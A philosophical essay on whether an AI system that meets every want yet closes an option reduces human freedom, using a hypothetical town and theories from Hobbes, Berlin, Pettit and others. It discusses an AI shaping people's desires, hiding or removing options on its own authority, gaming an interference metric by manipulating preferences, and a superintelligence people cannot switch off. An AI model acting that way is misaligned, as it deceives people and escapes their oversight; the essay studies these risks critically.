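# Human agency and meaningful choice when AI satisfies people's wants but removes some options

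## A world where every want is met and some options are gone

Human agency is people's capacity to form aims, act on them and affect what happens. Philosophers and economists often treat it alongside freedom, choice and well-being, and in ordinary life these tend to rise and fall together because a person who can do more can generally get more of what she wants. An artificial intelligence (AI) system able to supply almost anything might break this link by giving people all they ask for while preventing them from doing some things they could otherwise have done. If nobody wanted to do those things, it is not obvious that anyone has lost anything, and people who feel sure that something has been lost may disagree about what it is.

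*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 data analysts worked with an AI agent. At each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts were free to pick either, yet they followed the agent in 86% of their analytical decisions, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

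Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", published in the American magazine Astounding Science Fiction in 1947, is an early statement of this worry. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction places it in the years after the atom bomb, when authors grew suspicious of technology and more ambivalent about robots. Its main character, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids until he faces competition from the humanoids, small black robots whose Prime Directive is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They judge driving too dangerous for people and plan to put a humanoid in every car. When Underhill protests that he would rather run his own business and take care of himself, one of them replies that it is "no longer necessary for men to care for themselves". By the end, the humanoids are operating on the brains of people who resist. Underhill insists that he is "perfectly happy" so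 that they will not operate on him, in a passage reprinted in Galaxy Press' *The Story Behind Jack Williamson’s With Folded Hands*.

Williamson, however, mixes the complaint that people lose options with the complaint that they don't get what they want. Underhill wants to keep his business and drive his car, and the humanoids stop him. Only surgery brings people's wants into line with what they get. Testing whether an option matters when nobody wants it requires a case where everyone gets what they want.

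### The town

Suppose an AI system runs a town and supplies whatever the residents ask for. They can live on the coast, in the city, on a farm, or outside the system's care, where they would have to provide their own food, housing and medical treatment. Every resident lives where they prefer, and nobody currently wants to live outside the system's care. The system then removes that option.

An option is something a person can do if she tries, whether or not she wants to, and her option set is all the options open to her in a given choice. Each resident's option set was {coast, city, farm, outside} on Monday and is {coast, city, farm} on Tuesday. Want satisfaction is the same on both days, where a person's want is satisfied if she gets what she actually prefers, whatever else was available. A woman who lived by the sea on Monday still lives there on Tuesday, in the same house and with the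 same neighbours.

The system grants every request that anyone makes. It would refuse a request to live outside, but nobody discovers this because nobody asks. Monday and Tuesday therefore differ only in what would happen if someone tried to live outside. A person may also have no wish to live outside but still wish that she could. If any resident feels that way, the system has frustrated a want and the puzzle is much easier, so the plain case assumes that no resident does.

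Even so, the plain case leaves five details open, and judgements about the town are likely to move with them.

| What varies | One version of the town | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone wanted the lost option | Nobody ever wanted to live outside | Some residents wanted to until last year |
| Whether people know | The system announced the closure | They believe the road is still open |
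| Whether the system shaped their wants | Their tastes are older than the system | It spent years making "outside" seem dreadful |
| Whether the loss is reversible | The town could rebuild the road in a year | The land and the tools are gone for good |
| Who decided | The residents voted for it | The system acted alone |

That makes thirty-two towns, and there is no reason to expect one answer for all of them.

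If some residents wanted to live outside until last year, it matters why they stopped. Their wishes may have changed as they grew older. They may also have stopped wanting what they could see they were about to lose, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. Or the system may have changed what they wanted. The ethicist Brian Patrick Green expects this last possibility. In *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, he argues that AI can twist desires through recommendations, nudges and addiction until people "express wants placed in us by AI". His essay is a warning and offers no measurements, but if AI did shape the residents' wants this way, "everyone got what she wanted" is a much weaker defence of the town.

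Hiding the loss of an option is a further harm. A resident who puts up with small annoyances because she thinks she could always leave is relying on something false. She would have reason to object to the deception even if the lost option were worthless.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how much effective influence people have at a given time, scored from 0 to 1, from the conditional probability that they never lose that influence for good. People might have little influence today but good prospects of regaining it. The paper uses "permanent disempowerment" only for survivors who have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. The town's two versions differ in the same way. In the limiting case, the system would reopen the road the moment anyone asked. A person who tried could then still go, so the option was never closed.

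A vote seems to make the closure more respectable, though it binds the residents who voted against it and the children who had no vote. Green would reject the vote entirely. He holds that choosing such a future is not truly voluntary in the sense of informed consent, and he compares it to selling oneself into slavery. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) are more accepting of deference. They note that adults sometimes willingly hand authority to others and that this need not be a problem, although the potential for harm grows without informed consent or safeguards. The two positions are closer than they sound, because both depend on how well the residents understood what they were giving up.

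### How an option can be lost

The most obvious way for the system to remove the option of going outside is to lock the gate. But the option can also disappear or shrink while the gate stays open.

The system might penalise leaving. Anyone may go, but those who do lose hospital care or can never return. By the strict definition, the option to leave survives, because a person can still take it if she tries. But the penalty removes a better option, which is to live outside and come back for hospital care. Such penalties are easy to overlook if one describes options too broadly.

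The AI might instead hide the option. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes a recruiter who reviews an AI-generated shortlist and a procurement director who sees a ranked list of suppliers. Each approves the final decision, but the system has already determined what gets their attention and what is left out. The recruiter could in principle hire someone who is not on the list, but in practice she would have to know that there was someone to look for. A town map that showed no road would affect the residents in the same way.

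People also lose options when they lose the skills those options require. If the system made living outside it unnecessary for a generation, there could be nobody left who can set a bone or store grain through a winter. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of automation causes this atrophy, and that it degrades the abilities people need to oversee AI agents. Green distinguishes deskilling from dependency, where AI does a job that no human could ever do. Dependency doesn't take away anyone's skills, but people can't get the job done without the AI. He thinks that if deskilling and dependency both went far enough, people would still choose their ends but would have lost all the means of achieving them.

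That conclusion does not always follow. Sharma and colleagues hold that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no less empowered. On their account, losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them. Satellite navigation still lets her find her way. The skills for living outside the system's care are different, because someone who loses them can no longer live that way, and relying on the system cannot make up for the loss.

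Finally, an option can stay open and become pointless. Nobody forbids Underhill to sell androids. But one customer admits that her android does everything the guarantee promised and still returns it, because she has seen a humanoid. One of his three salesmen quits, and the bank will no longer lend to him. He can go on opening the office every morning, though it does him little good. In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) finds fear of a similar loss behind present-day worries about work. She cites an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 64% said they worried about job losses from AI, and polls in which most people preferred creating well-paid jobs to direct government income support. She reads these results as fear of losing a social role, and with it agency and status. The polls fit that reading, but people might also prefer jobs because they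 doubt that the income support would last.

### Agency, autonomy, freedom of choice and well-being

Saying that the residents have less freedom is different from saying that they are worse off, and much confusion comes from treating the two claims as the same. Freedom of choice is having several options open, including ones a person does not prefer. By simple count, it falls on Tuesday from four options to three, though counting may not be the right way to measure it. Autonomy is directing one's own life by aims one can examine, endorse and revise. Well-being is how well a person's life is going for her.

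Freedom of choice, autonomy and agency can vary separately. Suppose one resident has thought hard about where to live, has chosen the coast for reasons she would defend, and could change her mind tomorrow in favour of the farm. Closing "outside" reduces her freedom of choice but seems to leave her autonomy unchanged. A second resident, in a town where all four options are open, asks the system every year where he should live and goes where it sends him. He has more freedom of choice than she has but less autonomy. A third skilfully builds harbours to fulfil ambitions that the system planted in him. He has plenty of agency, since he forms plans and changes the coastline, but the aims are hardly his own.

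What a researcher can find depends on which of these she measures. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic or her actions do not fit her values. The researchers chose this definition partly because they could see only single conversations, and it deliberately leaves out a person's circumstances. Even a prisoner can count as empowered if he understands his situation and acts from his own values. The residents could therefore pass on all three counts even with "outside" closed. Sharma and colleagues also recognise a more structural kind of disempowerment, in which the range of actions available to people narrows, and the town is an example of this kind.

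Their results are still relevant to the town, because the researchers tested whether people's approval is a good guide. Severe potential for disempowerment was rare, and its most common form appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among the conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and the researchers mostly measured the risk of disempowerment rather than actual disempowerment. They also acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. Even so, a system that learned only from approval could move people towards handing over their decisions while they reported that they liked it.

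### Pleasure, desire and the objective list

Whether the residents are worse off depends on what well-being is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out the three standard answers: pleasure, the satisfaction of desire, and a list of goods that do not reduce to either.

According to hedonism, well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity. On this view, the closure harms the residents only if it makes some experience worse, for instance because the thought of a locked gate bothers them. If the thought would bother them, the system serves them better, other things equal, by keeping the closure secret. Many people will see that as a reason to doubt hedonism, as they do the experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience a person wants. Hedonists can reply that such intuitions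 are useful habits of mind, which people have because pleasure comes most reliably to those who don't aim at it directly.

Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, so they seem to give no grounds for objecting to a system that gives the residents everything they want. But the simplest versions have well-known problems, some of which arise in the town. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates, every morning, a strong desire for more of it, which the user can always satisfy for free. If well-being were the sum of satisfied desires, becoming an addict would improve her life. A system that planted small wants in the residents and then met them would raise their total in the same way.

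Philosophers therefore give more weight to desires about one's life as a whole, which raises the case most like the town's, the orphan monk. He has trained in a monastery since early childhood. He is free to leave and work as a cook or a gardener at a grange, but he stays because he has no conception of either life. He gets what he wants, yet his life might have gone better outside. All three lives are open to him, so his problem is ignorance. Residents who grew up in the system's care could be just as ignorant of life without it, and on Tuesday they also lose the means of learning what it is like.

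The usual repair to the desire theory is to count what a person would desire if she knew all the relevant facts. Residents have then lost nothing if they would still choose the coast, the city or the farm once informed, but the system has denied the best life for them to any who would choose "outside". However, the encyclopedia's entry says that on a genuine desire theory a person benefits only from getting what she actually desires, so giving her something she would want only if better informed does her no good. By that standard, "outside" was of no benefit to an uninformed resident on Monday either. It would have become a benefit if she had learned more and come to want it, so a desire theorist who thinks the closure harms her has to point to that possible future.

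Objective-list theories allow a more direct complaint. On most versions, goods such as knowledge and friendship benefit a person whether or not she wants them, and some philosophers add autonomy, understood as living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. If autonomy is on the list, people in the town could have lost something, but this does not show that they have. The woman who chose the coast for good reasons is still living her own life reflectively with three options, and a defender of the list would have to explain how the missing road makes that life less her own. That is easier to explain if the system hid the closure or shaped people's wants.

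Critics call objective list theories élitist because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. A defender can reply that the listed goods benefit a person only when they also please her or satisfy a desire. But then an option that nobody wants or misses would not benefit the residents, and the theory could no longer count its removal as a loss to them.

At first sight, then, only an objective list gives much support to the idea that the residents are worse off in the plain case, and that support depends on what is on the list. But someone can accept that every resident is exactly as well off on Tuesday as on Monday and still object to what the system did. To do so, she has to reject welfarism, the view that well-being is the only value, and name something else that the residents had on Monday and now lack, most obviously freedom.

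## Freedom when the lost option was not wanted

Thomas Hobbes would have said that the residents are exactly as free on Tuesday as they were on Monday. Isaiah Berlin would have said that they are less free, because the system has removed an option. The Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit holds in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that a person lacks freedom in a choice whenever someone else could interfere in it at will, even if they never do. On this view, the residents were already unfree on Monday if the system could have removed any of the four options at its own discretion.

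For Hobbes, a person is free if nobody blocks the option she prefers (non-frustration). For Berlin, she is free if nobody blocks any of her options, preferred or not (non-interference). For Pettit, she is free if nobody has the unchecked power to block any of them (non-domination).

### The tennis court and the open doors

Hobbes defended his view in a long quarrel about free will with the bishop John Bramhall, which began in the 1640s. In one case they argued over, a man is deciding whether to play tennis while the door of the court is shut. Hobbes answered that the door does not impede the man until he has a will to play, so if he decides to stay at home, it has not impeded him. On this view, the gate in the plain case of the town is not an impediment, because nobody wants to do what it prevents.

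In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", Berlin described liberty much as Hobbes had, as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires. He withdrew this description when he reprinted the lecture in 1969. He pointed out that if freedom were a matter of satisfied desires, one could increase it just as well by getting rid of desires. A ruler could then make people free by conditioning them out of whatever wants he had decided not to satisfy. Berlin instead compared options to doors, and held that a person's freedom depends on how many doors are open to her, how wide they are open and where they lead, whether or not she wants to go through them.

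The usual example, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), is the perfectly contented slave, who can do everything she desires and is still a slave. Berlin compared getting rid of a desire that can't be satisfied to ending the pain of a wounded leg by cutting off the leg instead of healing it. Philosophers who follow Berlin therefore define freedom by what a person might desire to do, rather than what she happens to desire.

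In a 2011 article, "The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference", Pettit recast Berlin's reasoning as a proof by contradiction, which he called the adaptation argument. Applied to the town, it runs like this:

1. Suppose that non-frustration is enough for freedom in the choice between the coast and outside.
2. If the system blocks "outside" and a resident wants to live there, she is unfree in that choice.
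3. If she wanted to live on the coast, she would be free in it.
4. So she can make herself free, without changing anything about the system, by coming to prefer the coast.
5. But nobody can make herself free just by fitting her wants to whoever is blocking her.
6. So non-frustration is not enough for freedom.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from the supposition. Step 4 requires only that a change of wants, whatever its cause, would bring the freedom back, so it doesn't matter that people mostly can't choose their wants. The argument then depends on step 5, which some people reject. The encyclopedia's entry cites the philosopher John Macmurray for the view that one can become freer by desiring less. Stoics, ascetics and Buddhist sages have sought something similar, a retreat into what Berlin called an "inner citadel" that no outside force can reach.

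A follower of Hobbes could also object that the contented slave is an unfair example, because slavery involves beatings and forced labour, and we distrust contentment that develops under such conditions. The woman on the coast never wanted to live outside and has had nothing to adapt to. It is much less absurd to say that she is as free as ever than to say it of the slave.

This is a fair point about the example, but it doesn't rescue the theory. Non-frustration implies the same conclusion about her as about a resident whose wish to leave was cut out of his brain by the system, as the humanoids threatened to do to Underhill. To tell the two apart, the Hobbesian has to add a condition about how people come by their wants, so non-frustration is no longer enough by itself. Even the amended view would find no loss of freedom in the plain case. Anyone who thinks there is one has to hold, with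 Berlin, that a shut door counts as a loss of freedom even for someone who was never going to use it.

There is some reason to think that losing an option limits a person's choice even if he turns out not to want it. In Bramhall and Hobbes's example, a man is still deciding whether to play tennis. If the court is shut, he can't play, so he is wrong to think that he is choosing whether to play. He can only decide whether to try. If he ends up not wanting to play, that doesn't change this, because he loses interest only after deliberating in the belief that both options were open to him.

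### Expected interference

The philosophers Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson tried to measure interference in "Freedom from Fear" (2007). They begin with a house that they would like to paint white, in a city that forbids it. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, quotes the passage at length. It would be too late, Goodin and Jackson argue, to say that the ordinance affects their freedom only once the constable knocks, and too early to take fright at every remote chance that a constable might appear. They conclude that freedom is the absence of probable impediments. For a choice between A and B, the expected interference is

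P(A)P(Int if A) + P(B)P(Int if B)

where P(A) is the probability that the person chooses A, and P(Int if A) is the probability that someone interferes if she does.

The gate is shut, so the system always interferes with a choice to live outside, and it never interferes with a choice of the other three places to live. Suppose that at first 20% of the residents' choices would be for "outside", so expected interference is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. A few years later nobody wants to live outside any more, and expected interference is 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. By this measure the residents have become entirely free of interference, even though the gate is still shut.

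So the adaptation argument applies to Goodin and Jackson as well as Hobbes, because the term P(A) makes the measure of people's freedom depend on what they want. A system could exploit this if its designers told it to minimise expected interference. It would get the same score by opening the gate, which takes P(Int if A) to zero, or by influencing people until nobody wanted to leave, which takes P(A) to zero.

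Goodin and Jackson's number is a sensible guide to what a person has reason to fear, and a resident with no wish to leave has little to fear from the gate. It is a worse guide to what she is free to do. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend freedom as non-interference, also use probabilities but avoid this problem. Carter and Shnayderman (2018) explain in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”* that Carter and Kramer consider how likely it is that someone would prevent an action if the agent attempted it, regardless of how likely she is to attempt it. For "outside", that probability is 1 both before and after the want disappears.

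Goldwater thinks probabilities are irrelevant here. He argues that a prison wall interferes with a prisoner throughout his sentence, even while he sits still, and that a law makes people unfree to do what it forbids even if they never break it. Otherwise a prisoner could free himself by sitting still. One objection is that a wall nobody is pushing against has only a tendency to interfere. Goldwater replies that the wall actually interferes with the prisoner's escape even though the escape is only possible, just as glass is actually fragile even when it isn't breaking.

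The same applies to the system not letting people out. It has already done something to the residents before any of them tries the gate. Goldwater's argument, however, depends on the prisoner being unfree, which he treats as a fact that any theory must explain. Someone willing to say that a prisoner who loves his cell is free can reject the argument, but few people will want to say that.

### Willing residents

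The residents may still be in the town willingly. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke distinguished acting voluntarily from being at liberty. He imagined a man who is carried, fast asleep, into a room with someone he longs to see, and locked in. The man wakes up, is glad of the company and stays. Locke thought nobody would doubt that he stays willingly, yet he is not at liberty to leave. He acts voluntarily because he does what he prefers, but to be at liberty he would also have to be able to leave if he preferred to. If an inspector asked the residents whether they were living in the system's care willingly, they would all truthfully say yes, and he still would not know whether the gate would open for them.

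Harry Frankfurt's 1969 article "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" argues against the principle that a person is morally responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise. In Frankfurt's example, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and will step in to change the decision only if Jones is about to decide to do something else. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does not intervene. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Black played no part in what Jones did. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is as responsible as he would have been if Black had not existed.

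Critics of the example ask how Black knows what Jones will decide. If an earlier sign guarantees the decision, the example seems to assume that Jones's decisions are already determined, and the two sides already disagree about whether people can be responsible under those conditions. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise after giving it. Frankfurt's defenders have answered with more elaborate cases, and the dispute continues.

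The town example doesn't depend on the outcome. Black stands ready to change what Jones decides, whereas the system only stops people who have already decided to leave, so the residents can still decide differently and Jones can't. If Jones is responsible for what he does, the residents can surely be responsible for where they live. A defender of the town might therefore say correctly that they stay for their own reasons and are responsible for that choice, but it doesn't follow that they were free to leave.

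### The doorkeeper

It would be strange to leave Black out of an account of how free Jones is, even though Black never interferes. Pettit's second argument is about people in Black's position. Danaher (2013), in *Freedom*, summarises it as the ingratiation argument, and Pettit builds it to match the adaptation argument step by step. In this version of the case, the system has full discretion over each request to leave.

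1. Suppose that non-interference is enough for freedom in the choice between the coast and outside.
2. If the system has the power to block either option and is disposed to block "outside", a resident is unfree in that choice.
3. If it were disposed to block neither, she would be free, even with its power unchanged.
4. So she can make herself free by pleasing the system until it lets her have her way.
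5. But nobody can make herself free by cosying up to whoever has power over her.
6. So non-interference is not enough for freedom.

Danaher admits that he finds the absurdity in step 5 less compelling than the earlier one. Pettit's example comes from Mary Wollstonecraft, who described wives when law and custom put them under their husbands' control. A wife who charmed a fairly benevolent husband might find that he never stood in her way. But we also make ourselves agreeable to a friend so that he will take us hiking at the weekend, and nobody thinks this shows a lack of freedom. Pettit's explanation is that the wife, unlike the hiker, needs permission for everything she does, because social institutions have given her husband that authority.

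That seems right about the two cases, but it also shows a weakness in the argument. The wife's case differs from the hiker's because her husband dominates her, and whether domination takes away freedom is the question in dispute. The two arguments are also less parallel than they look. A resident who charms the system gets the gate open and can walk through it, while learning to love the coast doesn't change the gate. Accepting step 5 of the second argument means ignoring this change in what she can do, and a follower of Berlin has some reason to refuse.

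Carter and Kramer do refuse, and they explain what the flatterer has lost. They count the sets of actions that a person could perform together or one after another. Carter and Shnayderman illustrate this with the philosopher Joel Feinberg's comparison of a person's liberties to railway lines, where one branch may open up many more and another may lead into a siding. If the system lets a resident out only when she has been polite to it, she can be polite and leave, be polite and stay, or be rude and stay, but she cannot be rude and leave. Someone who doesn't need the system's permission to leave has all four combinations, so the flatterer is less free overall even though nobody ever stops her. Adapting her preferences doesn't change the count. A resident who has talked herself into preferring the coast has not regained any combination that includes "outside", so her overall freedom is as low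 as it was when she minded.

On this view, domination reduces freedom because it makes interference more likely, so freedom need not be defined as the absence of domination. Even a kind master may become unkind or be replaced by a worse one, and that probability already reduces the slave's freedom.

Pettit answers that freedom doesn't depend on how probable interference is. Republicans, as philosophers in his tradition call themselves, hold that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere at will, however unlikely that is. Otherwise a slave with a master who was sufficiently unlikely to interfere would count as very nearly free. Goldwater describes the disagreement as one about whether slaves are necessarily unfree. Pettit holds that a slave is unfree by virtue of being a slave, while Carter and Kramer treat the slave's unfreedom as an empirical matter, though a very dependable one.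 Liberals reply that such masters hardly exist, and that a slave who had one would not live with the precariousness and constant fear that make us call slaves unfree.

Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, sees two ways in which the liberal and republican definitions of freedom could yield the same judgements. Power and probable interference might be the same thing, or they might be different things that usually occur together. It is hard to tell which is true of human masters, because people with great power over others tend to use it eventually. A stable and kind AI system might have complete control over whether people have an option, yet almost no chance of ever removing it. We would then have to decide whether the power or the probability of interference matters.

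The table shows the verdicts on the choice to live outside, assuming that the system acts on its own authority and, in the third row, will certainly never use its power.

| The gate | Non-frustration | Expected interference | Non-interference | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut, and 20% of choices would be for "outside" | Those who would choose it are unfree | 0.2 | Unfree | Unfree |
| Shut, and nobody would choose it | Free | 0 | Unfree | Unfree |
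| Open, but the system could shut it at will | Free | 0 | Free | Unfree |
| Open, and the residents control the lock | Free | 0 | Free | Free |

### A friendly master

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, applies Pettit's theory to the third row. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that once computers got control, people would survive only if the computers allowed it, and that with luck the computers might keep them as pets. Since then, much AI safety research has been about how to make sure that a system far more intelligent than people would treat them well. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that "the pets of kind owners are still pets", so succeeding at this would not be good enough.

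His argument rests on Pettit's conditions for domination, under which one party dominates another if it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interfering party to track the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. Pettit now stresses that "arbitrary" means unchecked and does not imply that the interference is wrong. For Pettit, interference includes removing an option, replacing it with a penalized version, and misrepresenting it, so locking the gate, cutting off hospital care for anyone who leaves, and printing a map without the road would all qualify.

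He also distinguishes dominating a person from dominating one of her choices. The more serious complaint concerns what he calls basic liberties, the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as changing where one lives. A person under such power is unfree even if she learns of it only afterwards.

Sparrow considers several ways a friendly system might escape the charge. It might interfere only when this is good for us, but so might a benevolent dictator. It might ask us what we want and carry it out, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed. Sparrow sees some merit in this, since people can clearly use AI as a tool for their own ends. But republicans want power to be "hostage to reason". Sparrow takes this to mean that a government must justify itself in terms its citizens accept, and that if it fails to convince them, they must be able to stop it, in the last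 resort by overthrowing it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, so even if it listened to them, it could stop at any time.

Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. He expects people to pander to a superintelligence as dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them. Contented residents might feel no need to do so, but they would still fail the test if they depended on the system's goodwill. Pettit's criterion is whether another's power gives people good reason for fear or deference, and such dependence gives residents good reason to stay in the system's favour.

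Sparrow concludes that if there is a real risk of creating a superintelligence, we should reconsider whether to research AI at all. He allows, however, that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become its pets.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, grants most of this but disputes what follows from it. If we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist because it would dominate us, by the same reasoning we should not want God to exist. A perfectly good God could also interfere in our choices without our control, and we could not remove him from power either. Luck avoids this conclusion by denying that we should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a decadent future humanity that sets out to attack every civilisation with advanced AI of its own. In one version, humanity's friendly system cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates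 all other sentient life. In the other, the system is able to act against those interests and intervenes. The second future is better, although the system dominates us in it. Luck thinks we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible while leaving room for a power that intervenes only when that is right.

His example is persuasive about aliens, but it gives less support to a system like the town's, because the intervention protects third parties from extermination, while a resident who goes to live on her own beyond the gate threatens nobody. Luck also draws on Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have some dominating power over their children because removing it would deprive children of care and intimacy, but he adds that adults lack the vulnerabilities that justify it. He may be right that domination is sometimes worth accepting, but he doesn't claim that it leaves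 people free. On his view, we would be giving up some freedom for something better.

### A system without a will

A rockfall that blocks the only road out of a valley removes an option for everyone who lives there, but it doesn't dominate them, because it has no will. If an AI system has no will of its own either, the town's gate may not dominate anyone.

Pettit's theory requires an agent, because it defines domination as subjection to another's will. Pettit also holds that the dominating party must know of its power, since someone unaware that he has the means to interfere is not strictly able to do so. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who wants to replace domination with "subordination" as the main complaint in politics, has a stricter requirement. On Pettit's reading of him, only individual natural persons can stand above or below one another, so no machine, however powerful, could by itself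 make anyone its inferior.

But the system in the town, unlike a rockfall, grants some requests and refuses others. And even if it is a mere mechanism, somebody may be directing it. Goldwater answers a similar worry about prison walls by pointing out that people design and maintain them to confine other people. If a company can tell the system which options to close, the residents depend on the company's will, and the objection only shifts the complaint from the system to the company.

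The hard case is a system that has no will and that nobody can redirect any longer. Pettit's objection then no longer applies, at least against anyone now alive. Berlin's may not apply either, since he defined liberty as an area in which a person can act without interference by other people. The residents would still have lost an option, as people can lose one to a flood.

### A system that would never do it

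Suppose instead that the system does have a will, and that it could shut the gate but never would. Sparrow replies that we would still be subject to its whims, because it could harm us if it wanted to. He says freedom requires that the machine be unable to act against our interests, presumably because its design makes it impossible for it to want to. He doubts that anything with such limits would count as a genuine agent. Luck answers that most readers cannot form a desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents.

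Luck seems right about agency, and his point challenges the claim that even this machine would dominate us, because a system that can never intend to shut the gate cannot shut it at will. Pettit holds that ignorance of one's means can remove the power to interfere, and being permanently unable to form the intention might do so too.

That would be a narrow guarantee, however. The town's system always gives people what they want, and it still removed "outside". A system that reliably serves people's interests doesn't protect them either if it decides what those interests are. Pettit calls that paternalism and counts it as a clear example of domination. Sparrow sees a further danger in permanently fixing a machine's motives, because its idea of our interests could come to differ from ours.

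The liberals Carter and Shnayderman make a related argument about reliability. If the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, they argue, then nobody is free to do anything, because some group could always take over the state and rule as it liked. They think the problem is worse for a theory that drops the word "arbitrary" and counts every possible constraint. On such a theory, a man is unfree to take a nap because his wife could stab him with a kitchen knife. Pettit's theory avoids the knife objection, since a decent state would punish the wife, but it doesn't avoid the objection about a coup.

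*Preserving Republican Freedom*, a defence of Pettit's position, sets out a more moderate standard. It accepts that no protection can rule out interference altogether where someone has the power to interfere, but holds that protections should make non-interference as probable as possible in each such scenario. This standard applies probability within each scenario, rather than to the overall risk of interference that liberals measure. Imagine two towns with open gates. In one, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the system will come to want the gate shut, and nothing could then prevent it. In the other, the chance is 1 in 10, but the residents have a lock that defeats 99 attempts out of 100. The yearly risk of a shut gate is the same in both, since 0.1 × 0.01 is also 0.001, so by the liberal measure the towns are equally free in this respect. A republican prefers the second town because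 its residents are 99% safe even if the system turns against them, while residents of the first would have no protection.

There is a practical case for the second town even for someone who agrees with the liberals about what freedom is, because it is easier to inspect a lock than to establish what a powerful system will want in twenty years. Kramer, who agrees with the liberals, says that the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to stop anyone from accumulating the power to oppress.

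### Whether the residents could stop it

The second town suggests a simpler objection, that people could limit the system's power. Sparrow assumes that a superintelligent machine could thwart any attempt to limit it. He takes this assumption from the literature on superintelligence, where he says it is an article of faith, and his conclusion depends on it. The argument fails for a system that people can overrule, correct or switch off, however much the system does for them.

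Pettit asks only that the checks provide adequate security, not perfect security, and he allows that social norms and the fear of losing others' esteem may sometimes restrain the powerful without the law. An AI system might not care what the residents thought of it, so they would have to rely more on formal controls. It also matters who holds these controls. If only the company's engineers can overrule the system, the residents depend on the engineers to keep their options open.

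Suppose the residents voted to close the road and could vote to reopen it. Berlin would still say they had fewer open doors. On Pettit's account they would not be unfree, because they would control the interference themselves, as long as those who lost the vote could contest it on equal terms. Goldwater reaches a similar conclusion while still treating freedom as non-interference. On his view, a law interferes with what it forbids, but it can leave people freer on balance if it protects them from worse interference. Both he and Pettit would need to know what the closure was for.

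For a check to work, the residents must also be able to cope with the consequences of using it. If they can no longer live without the system, they can hardly threaten to switch it off. The option to live outside may therefore have helped protect the residents on Monday, even though nobody wanted it. As long as people could leave and manage by themselves, the system had to take that possibility into account, and their access to the coast, the city and the farm did not depend entirely on its goodwill.

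## Ways to measure a set of options

Economists have proposed many ways to rank sets of options, though Berlin offered no formula for measuring them. To compare these methods, suppose the woman on the coast rates living there at 10, the city at 8, the farm at 6 and "outside" at 2.

Some of these rankings order sets by how much freedom they offer, and others by how good they are for the person choosing. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) point out in *Ranking Sets of Objects* that the two orderings can differ, because extra freedom may be worth nothing to the person who has it.

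### The best option

Economists usually value a set by its best member, and call that value the set's indirect utility. Monday's set is worth max(10, 8, 6, 2) = 10 and Tuesday's is worth max(10, 8, 6) = 10, so closing "outside" does not lower the value. The system could also close the city and the farm, and the woman's set would still be worth 10.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, proves that anyone who accepts four conditions must rank sets this way. First, sets containing one option rank as the person ranks those options. Second, adding an option never makes a set worse. Third, adding the same option to two sets never reverses their order. Fourth, if an option is at least as good as a set, and at least as good as another option, it is at least as good as the set with that option added. Someone who cares about choice will object to the fourth condition. The coast is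 at least as good as the city, the farm or "outside" individually, and the condition implies that having only the coast is at least as good as being able to choose among the other three.

Still, the woman can live in only one place, and she knows which one she wants. Foster asks how options she will certainly never take could add anything to her set. One answer is that she may not be certain she will never take them.

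### Tastes that may change

In 1979 the economist David Kreps analysed what he called a preference for flexibility. A person first chooses a set, then finds out what her tastes are, and only then chooses an option from the set. Suppose there is a probability of 0.05 that the woman will come to rate "outside" at 10, the coast at 4 and everything else lower. The expected value of her best option is then

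Monday: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 10 = 10

Tuesday: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7

The closure costs her 0.3, which is the probability that her tastes change multiplied by the 6 points she would lose if they did.

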